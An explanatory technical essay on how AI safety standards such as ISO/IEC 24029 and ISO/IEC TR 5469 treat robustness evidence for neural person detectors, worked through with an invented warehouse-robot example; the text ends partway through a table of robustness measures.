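# Robustness evidence in AI safety standards, and whether it answers the objections to certifying neural person detection

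## Neural person detection and the two objections to certifying it

A person detector is a neural network that takes camera images and reports where people are. Makers of cars, robots and factory machinery increasingly want to use one as a safeguard, so that a machine stops before it hits somebody. This use usually requires certification, a third party's confirmation that the product meets a standard. An inspector cannot read a trained network like a circuit diagram, and standards bodies have begun to set out what evidence developers should provide of robustness, a network's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs or conditions vary. Four documents are relevant: ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800.

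Critics raise two objections to certifying neural person detection. The first is that someone can print a pattern that hides its wearer from the network. The second is that, even without an attack, the network can fail in places that differ from those where its developers collected their images.

### From image to protective stop

Developers train a detector on a large set of images in which annotators have drawn a box around every person. Given a new image, the trained network outputs a list of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for boxes that contain a person and lowers it for other boxes. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that someone is there.

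Conventional software takes over from there. It drops every box whose score falls below a threshold, estimates how far away the remaining people are, and halts the machine if anyone is too close. In symbols, the machine stops when at least one candidate box *i* satisfies

*sᵢ* ≥ *τ* and *dᵢ* ≤ *D*

where *s* is the score, *τ* the threshold, *d* the estimated distance and *D* the distance at which the machine must react. A missed detection, the dangerous failure in this setting, happens when a person is in view and the detector does not report them. Either no box covers the person, or the box that does scores below *τ*.

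Lowering the threshold *τ* reduces missed detections but adds false stops for coat racks and stacked pallets. An operator whose machines halt needlessly every few minutes will push for a higher threshold or find a way to switch the safeguard off.

Engineers call the automatic halt a protective stop. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives it as an example of a safety function, alongside the emergency stop, which a person triggers.

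### The warehouse robot

A mobile robot, called "the warehouse robot" from here on, carries crates between shelves and must stop when a person is near. The figures here are invented but ordinary. The robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes ten images a second, and has to react to anyone within 2 metres. It covers 0.45 metres in the 0.3 seconds between taking an image and applying the brakes, then another 0.75 metres while braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. It therefore needs 1.2 metres to stop, which leaves 0.8 metres to spare.

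The robot moves 15 centimetres between images. It can miss a person standing in its path in five consecutive images and still stop short, but a sixth consecutive miss means a collision. Scattered misses therefore do little harm. The dangerous causes of misses are those that persist from one image to the next, such as a printed pattern on a vest or a badly lit aisle.

Robots of this sort fall within ISO's safety standard *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023), which includes clauses on detecting persons in the path and on testing that detection. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of public roads, public zones and severe conditions such as freezers, and one annex covers preparing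 the zone where the trucks run. A warehouse is thus a fairly easy setting for a detector, since the operator controls the lighting, the floor and access.

Commercial robots commonly use a laser scanner for this job. In the example, the camera network does it alone, with no backup if it misses a person.

### Functional safety, and where a network fits

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions working correctly. A safety function keeps a machine in a safe state, or brings it to one, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Both definitions come from IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems in all industries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats them.

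Engineers first decide how reliable a safety function has to be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. ISO 13849, the usual choice for machinery, has five performance levels, PL a to PL e. In the guide by IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, the choice of performance level depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they can still get out of the way. It is plausible that the warehouse robot could injure someone irreversibly, that people are in its danger zone often or for long, and that they can usually get out of the way because it moves at a brisk walking pace. These conditions lead to PL d.

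PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. This range applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and actuator. Their failure rates add up, so the camera and its network may account for only part of the total.

The hourly figure covers only random hardware failures, such as a relay sticking or a memory chip dying. Engineers have tables of how often such parts fail, and they keep the rate down with better components, self-tests and a second channel. Systematic faults, such as software bugs, undersized parts and mistakes in the logic, are in the design from the start, and no table gives their rate. Engineers guard against them with written specifications, reviews, and tests against the specification, and they do more of this at the higher levels.

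Suppose the warehouse robot fails to detect a worker kneeling at a low shelf. The camera, processor and program all worked as built, so this is not a random hardware failure, although a network can suffer those too when its chip fails. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines a systematic failure as one tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. The miss literally fits that definition, because the network will miss the worker again if given the same image, until somebody retrains it.

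The defences against systematic faults start from a specification, but nobody can specify in terms of pixels what a person looks like. The training data stand in for the specification. They will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible image, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A reviewer cannot trace a fault to a line of code. The usual repair is retraining, which can change the network's behaviour on images unrelated to the fault.

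Treating misses as random failures doesn't work either. A relay's failure rate depends mostly on the relay, but a detector's miss rate also depends on where it is used, and changes with the lighting and the workforce. A test score also can't be converted into an hourly failure rate. If a detector misses 1 percent of the people in its test images and its misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is one in a trillion (0.01⁶). If every miss instead repeats for as long as the person stays in view, the chance is one in a hundred. The true chance is somewhere between the two, and the 1 percent miss rate isn't enough to determine where.

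The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem, which the National Academies describe as systems operating as intended but encountering situations they cannot handle. The mature functional safety standards offer little help. When ISO/IEC TR 5469 was written, they did not address AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

### What it means to meet one of the documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of the standards in question. Their joint procedural rules, ISO/IEC (2026), set different rules for each type of document. An International Standard needs two-thirds of the votes of the participating national members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Committees publish a technical specification when the subject is still developing, and a publicly available specification (PAS)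 when the market needs something urgently. Both types may contain requirements. A PAS needs only a simple majority, and the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse within six years. A technical report is for information only and may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions.

A US standards developer, in this case UL, writes an American National Standard under rules on balanced membership and public comment, and the American National Standards Institute approves it.

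The ISO/IEC drafting rules use "shall" for requirements, which a developer must meet to claim conformity, and "should" for recommendations. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, so drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", and a clause asking for a "sufficiently robust" detector would break the same rule. Drafters also may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can check it in a reasonably short time. To ask for robustness, they must either name a measurable property or ask for a process and a record that the developer followed it.

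| Document | Type | Date | Sector | Contains requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Part 1: technical report; Part 2: International Standard | 2021; 2023 | Any | Part 1 no, Part 2 yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report | 2024 | Any | No |
| UL 4600 | American National Standard | 2020; third edition 2023 | Autonomous products, chiefly road vehicles | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification | 2024 | Road vehicles | Yes |

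The maker of the warehouse robot cannot, strictly speaking, conform to ISO/IEC TR 5469, because it contains no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only road vehicles, and UL 4600 is written mainly for them. A robot maker could borrow methods from both but would find it harder to claim compliance.

ISO and IEC deliberately leave open who checks conformity to a standard. Their drafting rules call for requirements that the manufacturer, the buyer or an independent body can assess, and only assessment by an independent body counts as certification. ISO itself does not certify anything, and a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

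Under European law, authorities presume that a machine meets the legal safety requirements if its builder follows a product standard that the EU has listed for this purpose. Most of the new EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, it requires makers of safety components whose behaviour evolves wholly or partly through machine learning to involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. That wording plainly covers a network that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it also covers one that the maker trains once and then freezes.

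### The two objections as arguments

The adversarial objection is based on the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a network miss or misidentify whatever carries it.

- **A1.** The evidence for a certified detector covers its test images and stated variations of them.
- **A2.** Outside that evidence there are images that plainly show a person and on which the detector misses that person.
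- **A3.** People can produce such images deliberately, for instance by wearing a printed patch in front of the camera.
- **A4.** If the detector misses a nearby person for long enough, the robot does not stop.
- **Conclusion.** A detector can pass its tests and still leave a person unprotected.

A2 is hard to deny but proves little on its own. There are so many possible images that a detector is bound to fail on some of them, but those images may never occur in any warehouse. A3 matters more because it implies that something a person wears to work could cause a failure. According to the National Academies, stickers and similar modifications have fooled vision systems in the physical world, and measured attacks on person detectors provide similar evidence.

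The distribution-shift objection applies even without an attacker. Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in the training and test data.

- **D1.** A test measures how often the detector misses people under the conditions in which the developers gathered the test images.
- **D2.** That rate can rise sharply when the conditions change.
- **D3.** Conditions in use will differ from the tested ones, partly in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
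- **D4.** The robot cannot reliably tell when they do.
- **Conclusion.** The test result does not establish how often the detector will miss people in use.

The National Academies give three causes of shift, all of which can occur in the warehouse. The training data may leave out some of the intended conditions, such as night work with only half the lamps on. The developers may have trained the detector on simulated images, which never quite match real ones. Or cases that were rare in the data may become common on site. This last cause requires only a change in the mix of cases. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 percent of people who stand and 5 percent of people who crouch. On a test set in which 1 percent crouch, it misses about 0.15 percent overall. In a warehouse with low shelves, where 30 percent crouch, it misses about 1.6 percent, or about ten times as many.

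Networks also pick up accidental cues. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If everyone in the training images wore a high-visibility vest, a person detector could learn to depend on the vest, and a test set from the same site would not reveal this. D4 is based on a related weakness. A network learns to represent only what its training task required, so it can represent something new as if it were familiar. A monitor that uses machine learning to check whether conditions are still normal will also make errors.

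The two objections call for different replies. The adversarial objection needs only one working patch, so a good average over many images does not answer it. A developer would have to show that no patch in some stated set works, keep patches out of the building, or deny A4 by adding a second kind of sensor. The distribution-shift objection is about how often the detector misses people, and the warehouse operator can do a good deal about that without changing the network, by controlling the lighting, restricting who comes in, and keeping the robot out of the cold store. Each of these measures narrows D3, but only for conditions somebody thought of beforehand.

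## Domains, perturbations and proofs in ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 surveys the available methods, and Part 2 covers mathematical proof. Part 3, on statistical testing, was still a draft in September 2026. Nothing in the series is specific to cameras or safety functions, so the maker of the warehouse robot would have to work out what each clause means for a person detector.

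### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

In Part 1, a technical report, ISO/IEC (2021) sort the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones.

Statistical methods measure performance over a set of inputs. For networks that output a number, the measures in Part 1 include the maximum error and the root mean square error (square each error, average the squares, take the square root). The two can differ widely. Suppose the warehouse robot's network also estimated distance, and that it was exactly right on 99 images but placed a person one metre too far away on the hundredth. The root mean square error would be only 10 centimetres, but the maximum error would be a metre, more than the 0.8 metres the robot has to spare.

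The obvious statistic for a person detector is the share of people it misses. To measure robustness, a tester compares this share on ordinary images with the share on altered ones, such as blurred copies.

Formal methods prove mathematically that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a stated set. Empirical methods, according to the certification company Nemko, draw on experiments, simulation and expert judgement. The bibliography of the Russian national edition, GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ)* (2022), lists field trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport and of a robot at a train station. In the warehouse, people could walk, crouch and reach in front of the robot while an observer noted whether it stopped. This would test the camera, network and brakes together, but only in as many encounters as the staff have time to stage.

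### The domain

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an International Standard and contains requirements. It starts from the domain, which it defines as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. In one example, face capture, the face must fill at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70 percent of it to be visible.

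A domain for the warehouse robot might cover people 0.5 to 5 metres away, in light between 50 and 500 lux, who are standing, crouching or kneeling, with a shelf hiding no more than half of the body. The developer needs attributes like these because there are too many possible images to list. At the usual 8 bits per colour, there are 256³ⁿ possible colour images of *n* pixels, which is a number with more than two million digits for a small image of 640 by 480 pixels.

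In the published standard, a set of clearly defined attributes "shall" determine the domain. Under the weaker wording of ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, a domain needed such attributes "to be of practical use". The published standard only recommends that the description of the domain be sufficient for the network to do its task, and that the training data be representative of the data the network will process in use. Training a network on images with no kneeling workers would therefore go against a recommendation without violating a requirement.

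The attributes describe a warehouse, but a formal method works on the network's numerical inputs, so someone has to translate "between 50 and 500 lux" into pixel values. Dimming is fairly easy to approximate by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Kneeling is much harder to express, because no simple formula turns the pixels of a standing worker into those of the same worker kneeling.

AZSTAND's *Süni intellekt (Sİ)* (2024), the Azerbaijani national edition of the identical international text, illustrates this problem with medical images. All the images are 100 by 100 pixels and come from the same device at the same distance. Even so, the domain is hard to define, because organs and the tissue around them vary in size and shape. The text suggests examining part of the domain along a parameter that the assessor understands, such as the volume of the organ or the brightness of the background.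 People in a warehouse vary a good deal more than these organs, so a domain that covers them would be harder to define.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Clause 5 of Part 2 describes four kinds of property that a developer can check over a domain.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For the warehouse robot, take a test image *x* of a worker 1.5 metres away and let the brightness vary by up to 30 percent either way. The detector is stable over that range if

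*s*(*b·x*) ≥ *τ* for every *b* from 0.7 to 1.3

where *b* is the brightness factor, *s* the highest score among the boxes that cover the worker, and *τ* the detector's threshold. That is a yes-or-no question. A developer can also leave the range open and ask how far the brightness can vary before the detector loses the worker.

A detector's output can be stable but wrong, for example if it misses the worker at every brightness. A stability criterion therefore relies, as ISO/IEC note, on knowing beforehand what the output should be. In the warehouse, an annotator must already have marked the worker in the original image.

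**Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. Here the developer sets a bound on the variation and checks whether the network stays within it, for instance

|*s*(*b·x*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *δ*

If the original score is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.6, a proof with *δ* = 0.25 shows that the detector keeps reporting the worker. If the original score is 0.65, the same bound doesn't show this, since the score could drop to 0.4. According to a note to the definition, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This looks like a mistake, because the 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes.

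**Relevance** ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. An example in AZSTAND's edition checks whether the pixels that matter most for recognising a vehicle lie on a particular part, such as the wheels. The same check could show that a person detector relies on the high-visibility vest. Relevance leaves more room for dispute than stability or sensitivity, since two networks can have completely different rankings and experts may accept both. The drafters want any protocol for comparing networks to include a way of settling such disagreements, and suggest a vote.

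**Reachability** concerns behaviour over many steps, when the network's outputs affect its later inputs. The developer specifies states the machine must never enter, such as a collision, and checks whether the machine can reach them from given starting states. If the environment is partly random, the result is the probability of reaching them.

Reachability is the closest of the four to what the warehouse operator cares about. The robot moves 15 centimetres closer to a standing worker with each image and needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the worker is first in range at exactly 2 metres, the robot must detect them by 1.25 metres, because at the next image it will be 1.1 metres away and too close to stop. The property to prove is that the robot never reaches 1.1 metres without having detected the worker.

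Proving this requires a model of how the environment responds to the robot. The standard's example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where the network's inputs are values such as positions and speeds, and the next values can be calculated from the equations of motion. A model for a robot with a camera would be far harder to write, because it would also have to generate the image the robot sees from each position, with the right worker, shelf and shadows in it.

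### Local and global robustness

Every proof needs a stated set of inputs, most commonly built around a test image. ISO/IEC call the resulting property local. In their example, the network has correctly classified an image as a car, and the property is that it still does so when the image is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees in either direction. A tester who tried every whole degree would check 11 images, including the original, but could not be sure about a rotation of 2.5 degrees, whereas a proof covers every angle in the range.

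ISO/IEC 24029 itself states the drawback that the guarantee is local to the test image and does not extend to other samples in the dataset. For the warehouse robot, a proof for an image of one worker in blue overalls does not cover the next worker, or the same worker a step further to the left. Ten thousand such proofs would establish that the detector works in ten thousand small neighbourhoods, but how well it works outside them would still be a statistical question, which depends on whether the test images are typical of the warehouse.

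A global property holds for all possible inputs. Developers can state one fairly easily when each input has a meaning of its own, as in the aircraft example, where they can give the valid range of each quantity. The brightness of a single pixel has no such meaning. Pixel 4,017 may show part of a face in one image and part of the floor in the next, so no range of brightness values for it separates images with a person from images without one.

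This is in some tension with the clause on stability criteria, under which a stability criterion establishes whether a property holds throughout a domain, "not just for a specific set of examples". The set of rotated car images is itself a small domain, and nothing in the definition prevents a developer from using it as one, though a developer might take the clause to rule out proofs about individual test images. A reader of a conformity claim therefore has to find out whether "stable over its domain" means stable in every condition the warehouse will ever present or stable when one photograph tilts by 5 degrees.

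### Proof, counterexample or no answer

In a formal assessment, the developer describes the network in a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviours, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets it. ISO/IEC give the example of asking whether altering any single pixel can change the network's label for an image. The answer is yes or no, but trial and error is a slow way to find it. In a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, there are about five trillion ways to alter one pixel, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 160 years.

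The method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. In the brightness example, a proof means that the detector reports the worker at every brightness in the range. A counterexample is a specific image in which the detector misses the worker, perhaps the one with a brightness factor of 0.74. Developers can look at the counterexample, check whether such an image could occur in the warehouse, and add similar images to the training data.

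An inconclusive result does not establish whether the property holds. Methods that always give a definite answer work poorly for accurate networks on complex data, and the methods that can handle such networks may fail to prove a property that holds. Part 2 has no rule for counting inconclusive results. A cautious assessor would treat them as failures, while a developer could report them more favourably as "no counterexample found".

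### What Part 2 requires and what it leaves open

The English text uses "shall" for the following requirements on domains, stability and sensitivity.

| What the developer must do | What the developer is free to choose |
|---|---|
| Define the domain by a set of clear attributes | Which attributes, and how wide their ranges are |
| Express a stability property in order to prove that the network keeps its performance on noisy inputs | The kind and amount of noise |
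| State at least the domain values, the output values and the expected property in a stability criterion | How many images to examine, and how many proofs are enough |
| Compare networks by a stability criterion only on the same task, domain and objective | Whether to compare networks at all |
| Carry out a sensitivity analysis over a domain when using it to determine whether the network stays bounded | The bound |

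Part 2 does not specify perturbation sizes, a pass mark, or the share of test images for which a developer must obtain a proof. The 5 degrees in the car example is only an illustration.

Suppose one robot maker examines brightness changes of 1 percent on 50 test images and obtains proofs for 20 of them. Another examines changes of 30 percent on 5,000 images and obtains proofs for 4,900. Both meet the requirements in the table if they have defined their attributes and stated their criteria. The first maker's report may be honest, but it provides almost no evidence that the robot will stop for people.

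The committee could hardly have set such numbers, because the series applies to speech, medical images and financial tables as well as to cameras, and a limit on brightness would mean nothing for most of these. The scope clause instead describes Part 2 as a methodology. Conformity with it shows that a developer has carried out and recorded the assessment in the prescribed way. Whether the results are good enough for a robot that works among people is left to the buyer, the certifier or a standard for that type of machine.

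### From design to operation

Clause 7 applies these properties to the stages of a network's life cycle. The Azerbaijani edition uses the same verb form for "shall" and "should", so its wording does not show which steps are binding.

During design, the developer uses the relevance criterion to examine which features the network has learned. If the network is a classifier, the developer also tests how well it separates classes by gradually widening the range of variation around each test image until the outputs for different classes begin to overlap. If "person" and "stacked pallets" overlap after slight dimming, while "person" and "forklift" stay separate under much stronger dimming, the developer knows which training images to collect next.

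According to AZSTAND's edition, formal methods do not replace statistical tests or field trials during validation. Ideally, formal methods would cover the whole domain. The drafters concede that this is often impossible, because the domain is too large or nobody can define it exactly, and they expect developers to justify which parts they have chosen, for example why they examined only standing workers.

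The developer also identifies the perturbations the network could encounter, which may be accidental, like a sensor defect, or deliberate, like an attack. A formal method can handle a perturbation only if the developer can write it as a function with at least one parameter that has a minimum and a maximum. Blur is easy to write this way because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Water drops on the lens have no such simple formula, so the developer may have to overlay artificial drops on the image instead.

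Perturbations can also occur together, and developers can combine the functions. The drafters prefer combinations in which the order makes no difference. Dimming and blurring an image, for example, give the same result in either order. The order matters with random noise, because blurring smooths only the noise already in the image.

A proof obtained in the laboratory may not hold for the deployed network, because most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, while a real chip rounds its results. Compilers may also rearrange the calculations, and engineers often store a network's values with fewer digits to make it run faster. In the warehouse robot, these changes could turn a score of 0.603 into 0.597, just below a threshold of 0.6. The developer should work out how large the rounding errors can get and include them in the analysis. Where this isn't possible, the developer supplies a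 cautious estimate and documents the assumptions behind it.

ISO/IEC 24029 states that conditions may change unexpectedly once the network is in operation, a point close to premise D3 of the distribution-shift objection. It proposes monitoring robustness to detect whether the network has left its planned domain. If robustness falls below the required level, the system can alert an operator or switch to a fail-safe mode.

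Formal analysis always takes more computing power, memory and energy than running the network itself. The standard gives the example of a network that produces ten outputs a second, of which the analysis can cover only some because it is too slow. The warehouse robot also takes ten images a second, and it has about half a second to notice a person at the edge of its range. Monitoring this slow could tell the operator in the evening that an aisle has become too dark, but it could not trigger a protective stop in time for someone standing there.

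For networks that keep learning in service, the developer compares each new version with the previous one on criteria fixed in advance. The developer also chooses the criteria for how much loss of robustness is acceptable.

### The draft of Part 3

ISO/IEC had not replaced the 2021 edition of Part 1 by August 2026. The main addition to the series is Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), which covers statistical methods. The members' vote on Part 3 had closed by June 2026, but it was still a draft in September, and its requirements may change.

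The draft extends the assessment beyond the intended domain. One example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany that receives Austrian German. Another is a system assessed on equal numbers of men and women and then used on a group that is 80 percent male. The second example resembles the warehouse where far more people crouch than in the test set. Developers must state which kind of robustness they are assessing. For conditions outside the intended domain, they must either name the other domains or give criteria for what counts as atypical. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations and, once the network is in use, regular checks on fresh data, with the risk assessment determining how often these checks take place.

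Unlike Part 2, the draft requires a pass mark for its main tests, though it leaves the value to the developer. The simplest test measures how far performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. The developer must set a limit on the drop before the assessment, considering the task, the use and existing good practice, and must justify it in the documentation. If the drop is smaller than the limit, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect. A developer who has set no limit at the outset must set one during design, after evaluating baseline performance, and so has some scope to choose a limit that the network will probably meet.

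A limit on the drop in performance can also pass a worse detector and fail a better one. Suppose the limit is two percentage points. A detector that misses 10 percent of people in good light and 11 percent in dim light passes. One that misses 0.1 percent in good light and 2.5 percent in dim light fails, although it misses far fewer people in both conditions. The draft treats performance as a separate property, but a robot maker would also need a limit on the miss rate, and no part of the series supplies one.

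For adversarial robustness, the draft suggests measuring how often the network errs when an attack may alter the input by up to a fixed maximum, but it gives no value for that maximum. It also sets no minimum sample size for its tests. If a detector found the person in all of 300 independent test encounters, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 percent of people under the same conditions. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

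## What ISO/IEC TR 5469 says about safety functions that use machine learning

ISO/IEC 24029 applies to all kinds of neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers the narrower case in which people's safety depends on AI. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC don't allow even recommendations in such reports, so TR 5469 describes good practice as if it were already happening. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition says that components "are inspected for sources of data drift", not that they should be.

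TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It deals only with protective devices, which IEC 61508 ranks second, after making the machine inherently safe and before informing its users. Halving the warehouse robot's speed would make it inherently safer before anyone considers the network, cutting its stopping distance from about 1.2 metres to 0.4.

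### Usage levels and technology classes

Clause 6 classifies AI by usage level, which describes how directly the AI affects the safety function, and by technology class, which describes how well engineers can develop and assess the AI using known methods. The table lists the usage levels, with invented examples from the warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | The network that determines whether someone is too close |
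| A2 | Works inside the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot | A tool that writes code for the lens check |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route planner that avoids busy aisles, so that the robot needs its protective stop less often |
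| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the two are kept apart | A network that counts crates on a separate computer |

Levels A1 to C allow only AI that has finished learning before the machine goes into use. At level D, the AI may continue to learn in service.

AI technology is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is in Class III if they cannot identify such requirements and methods.

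One product usually contains elements of several classes. The libraries that do a network's arithmetic are ordinary code and can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. Annex A, which reviews each technique in IEC 61508's software part, helps explain the difference. One technique is to test until every statement and branch of the program has been executed. This is demanding for conventional software, but a neural network typically has no branches, so a single image can execute nearly all of its code. The annex states that such coverage is less informative for a model than for traditional code.

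According to TR 5469, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough for Class III at levels A1 to C. The report therefore gives a manufacturer no justification for using a Class III network to control the protective stop. The network could still count crates at level D while a laser scanner handled the protective stop. Even a Class III route planner would be a problem, because it would be at level C, which falls under the same entry in the classification table.

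The division between Class II and Class III depends on whether the developer can identify additional methods, but TR 5469 doesn't specify how effective these must be or who judges them. Two robot makers could therefore put the same network in different classes, and the more optimistic one would choose Class II and have an easier time. Class II also has no fixed list of requirements. For every level from A1 to C, the table entry reads "appropriate set of requirements", and the developer has to work out that set from existing safety concepts and the literature surveyed in later clauses.

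### From properties to acceptance criteria

Clause 7 describes how to work it out. It divides the making and running of an AI system into data acquisition, "knowledge induction" (which includes training) and the generation of outputs, and calls this the three-stage realization principle. For the warehouse robot, developers collect images, train the network on them, and then run it on new images. At each stage they take the same steps:

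1. Choose desirable properties, such as robustness.
2. Break each property down into topics, which are often specific questions.
3. Find methods that address these topics.
4. Derive acceptance criteria from the methods, possibly with thresholds such as a limit on estimated uncertainty.

An overall argument then connects the criteria to a general principle for accepting risk. One such principle, ALARP, requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Under GAMAB, a camera-based robot that replaced one with a laser scanner would have to protect people at least as well.

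Annex B applies these steps to a car whose cameras feed a neural network. One desirable property is specifiability, which raises the question of how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. One topic at the training stage is the labelling policy. In the annex's example, two annotators independently mark lane boundaries in every image, and a third marks a random 10 percent. The corresponding measure is the distribution of labelling quality. The example has no pass mark, but a developer could add one, such as requiring two annotators to agree on 99 percent of the people in the images.

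Clause 7 of TR 5469 fills a gap in ISO/IEC 24029-2, which lets developers choose the size of a perturbation without relating it to any injury. A developer who follows clause 7 links each threshold to a property and a tolerable risk, so an assessor can ask why the limit is 2 percent and not 5. But developers still choose the properties case by case, and anyone who leaves out domain shift, TR 5469's term for distribution shift, will not derive a criterion for it.

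### Four criteria for the data

Clause 9 describes two ways to check a trained network. The first is to extract from it a description of its behaviour that people can understand. This is generally harder, but if it succeeded completely, engineers could treat the network as Class I. The second is to examine how the developers built the network and, above all, what data they used. Most of clause 9.3 is about this indirect method.

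It starts from the hazard analysis, in which engineers list how the machine could injure someone and how serious each risk is. In conventional software, they can usually write a separate countermeasure for each hazard and test it separately. In a network, the countermeasure is often more training data, and nobody can test the effect of the new images in isolation. Developers therefore check whether the data match the hazards. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives four criteria:

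- **a)** The data include examples of every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis.
- **b)** For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- **c)** For each such situation, the test data are large and diverse enough to cover completely the states the system could be in after training.
- **d)** For each such situation, the network's results on the selected test data stay stable under the variations to be expected among inputs that a human analyst would assign to the same group, scenario or use case.

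Suppose the hazard analysis lists a collision with a worker kneeling at a low shelf. To meet criterion a, the developer describes this risk by attributes, such as a kneeling posture, a partly hidden body and a distance under 2 metres, and makes sure there are images with these attributes.

For criterion b, the developer also checks how the other attributes vary among these images. If all of them were taken in daylight, the test would not cover kneeling workers at night. Where real images are lacking, the developer can add simulated ones, but then needs evidence that these are realistic enough.

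Three postures, three levels of light, four distances, three degrees of concealment and three kinds of clothing give 324 combinations. Annex C of TR 5469, which comes mostly from a single outside guideline, grades the effort by how demanding the requirements are. At the low level, the developer needs images for each attribute tied to a major risk and for combinations known to be dangerous. At the middle level, the target is in principle pairwise coverage, where every pair of values occurs together somewhere in the data. This takes at least 12 test cases here, because each of the four distances must occur with each of the three postures. At the high level, the developer sets the standard according to the severity of the risk and may choose triple-wise coverage, which would take at least 36.

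Pairwise coverage can leave out a dangerous combination of three conditions. The data may include a kneeling worker in dim light, a kneeling worker half hidden by a shelf and a half-hidden worker in dim light, yet no worker who is kneeling, half hidden and in dim light. Under Annex C, developers who can't collect enough training data for a case may also loosen the coverage standard, record this, and test the case individually in the complete system. The annex lists this among the measures for low-level requirements, but since each level includes the measures for the levels below it, developers could presumably do the same at the high level.

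To apply criterion c, a developer has to decide how much data is enough. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the amount depends partly on how reliably the safety function must reduce the risk, and the size of a human detection test should be based on the target failure rate and the desired confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters, so if the hazard analysis lists 20 situations, showing that rate for each one takes about 60,000. Ten images of the same worker taken within a second don't count as ten encounters, because they are nearly identical.

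For the same reason, splitting the data carelessly can make the test unreliable. If a developer shuffles all the images and sets aside every tenth one for testing, almost every test image will have a near-copy in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Clause 9.3.3 lists independence between training and test data under criterion d and suggests that separate teams or organisations could do the testing.

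Criterion d is the closest of the four to robustness. It resembles the stability property in ISO/IEC 24029, except that the set of inputs is defined by human judgement instead of by numbers the developer chooses, such as brightness factors from 0.7 to 1.3. For example, an analyst would put two workers kneeling at two shelves in the same group. Relying on judgement makes the criterion more relevant to a warehouse but harder to verify, because no simple formula describes such a group and a test can only sample it.

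The criterion covers only expected variations. Most people would put a worker whose vest has an adversarial patch in the same group as a worker in a plain vest. TR 5469 does not specify whether the patched vest counts as an expected variation, so the answer depends on the developer's hazard analysis.

Clause 9.3.3 suggests several ways to look for instability. In metamorphic testing, for example, the tester alters an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct output. A mirrored image of a worker still shows the worker, in the mirrored position, so a detector that finds the worker in only one of the two images has failed, even if nobody has labelled either image.

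### Robustness measures by level

Annex C also grades measures for making a network robust and for checking its robustness. It mostly names the measures without describing them, so the descriptions in the table follow common usage.

| Level of requirements | Measure | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Regularization | Penalises complexity during training, for example large weights, so that the network relies less on accidental details |
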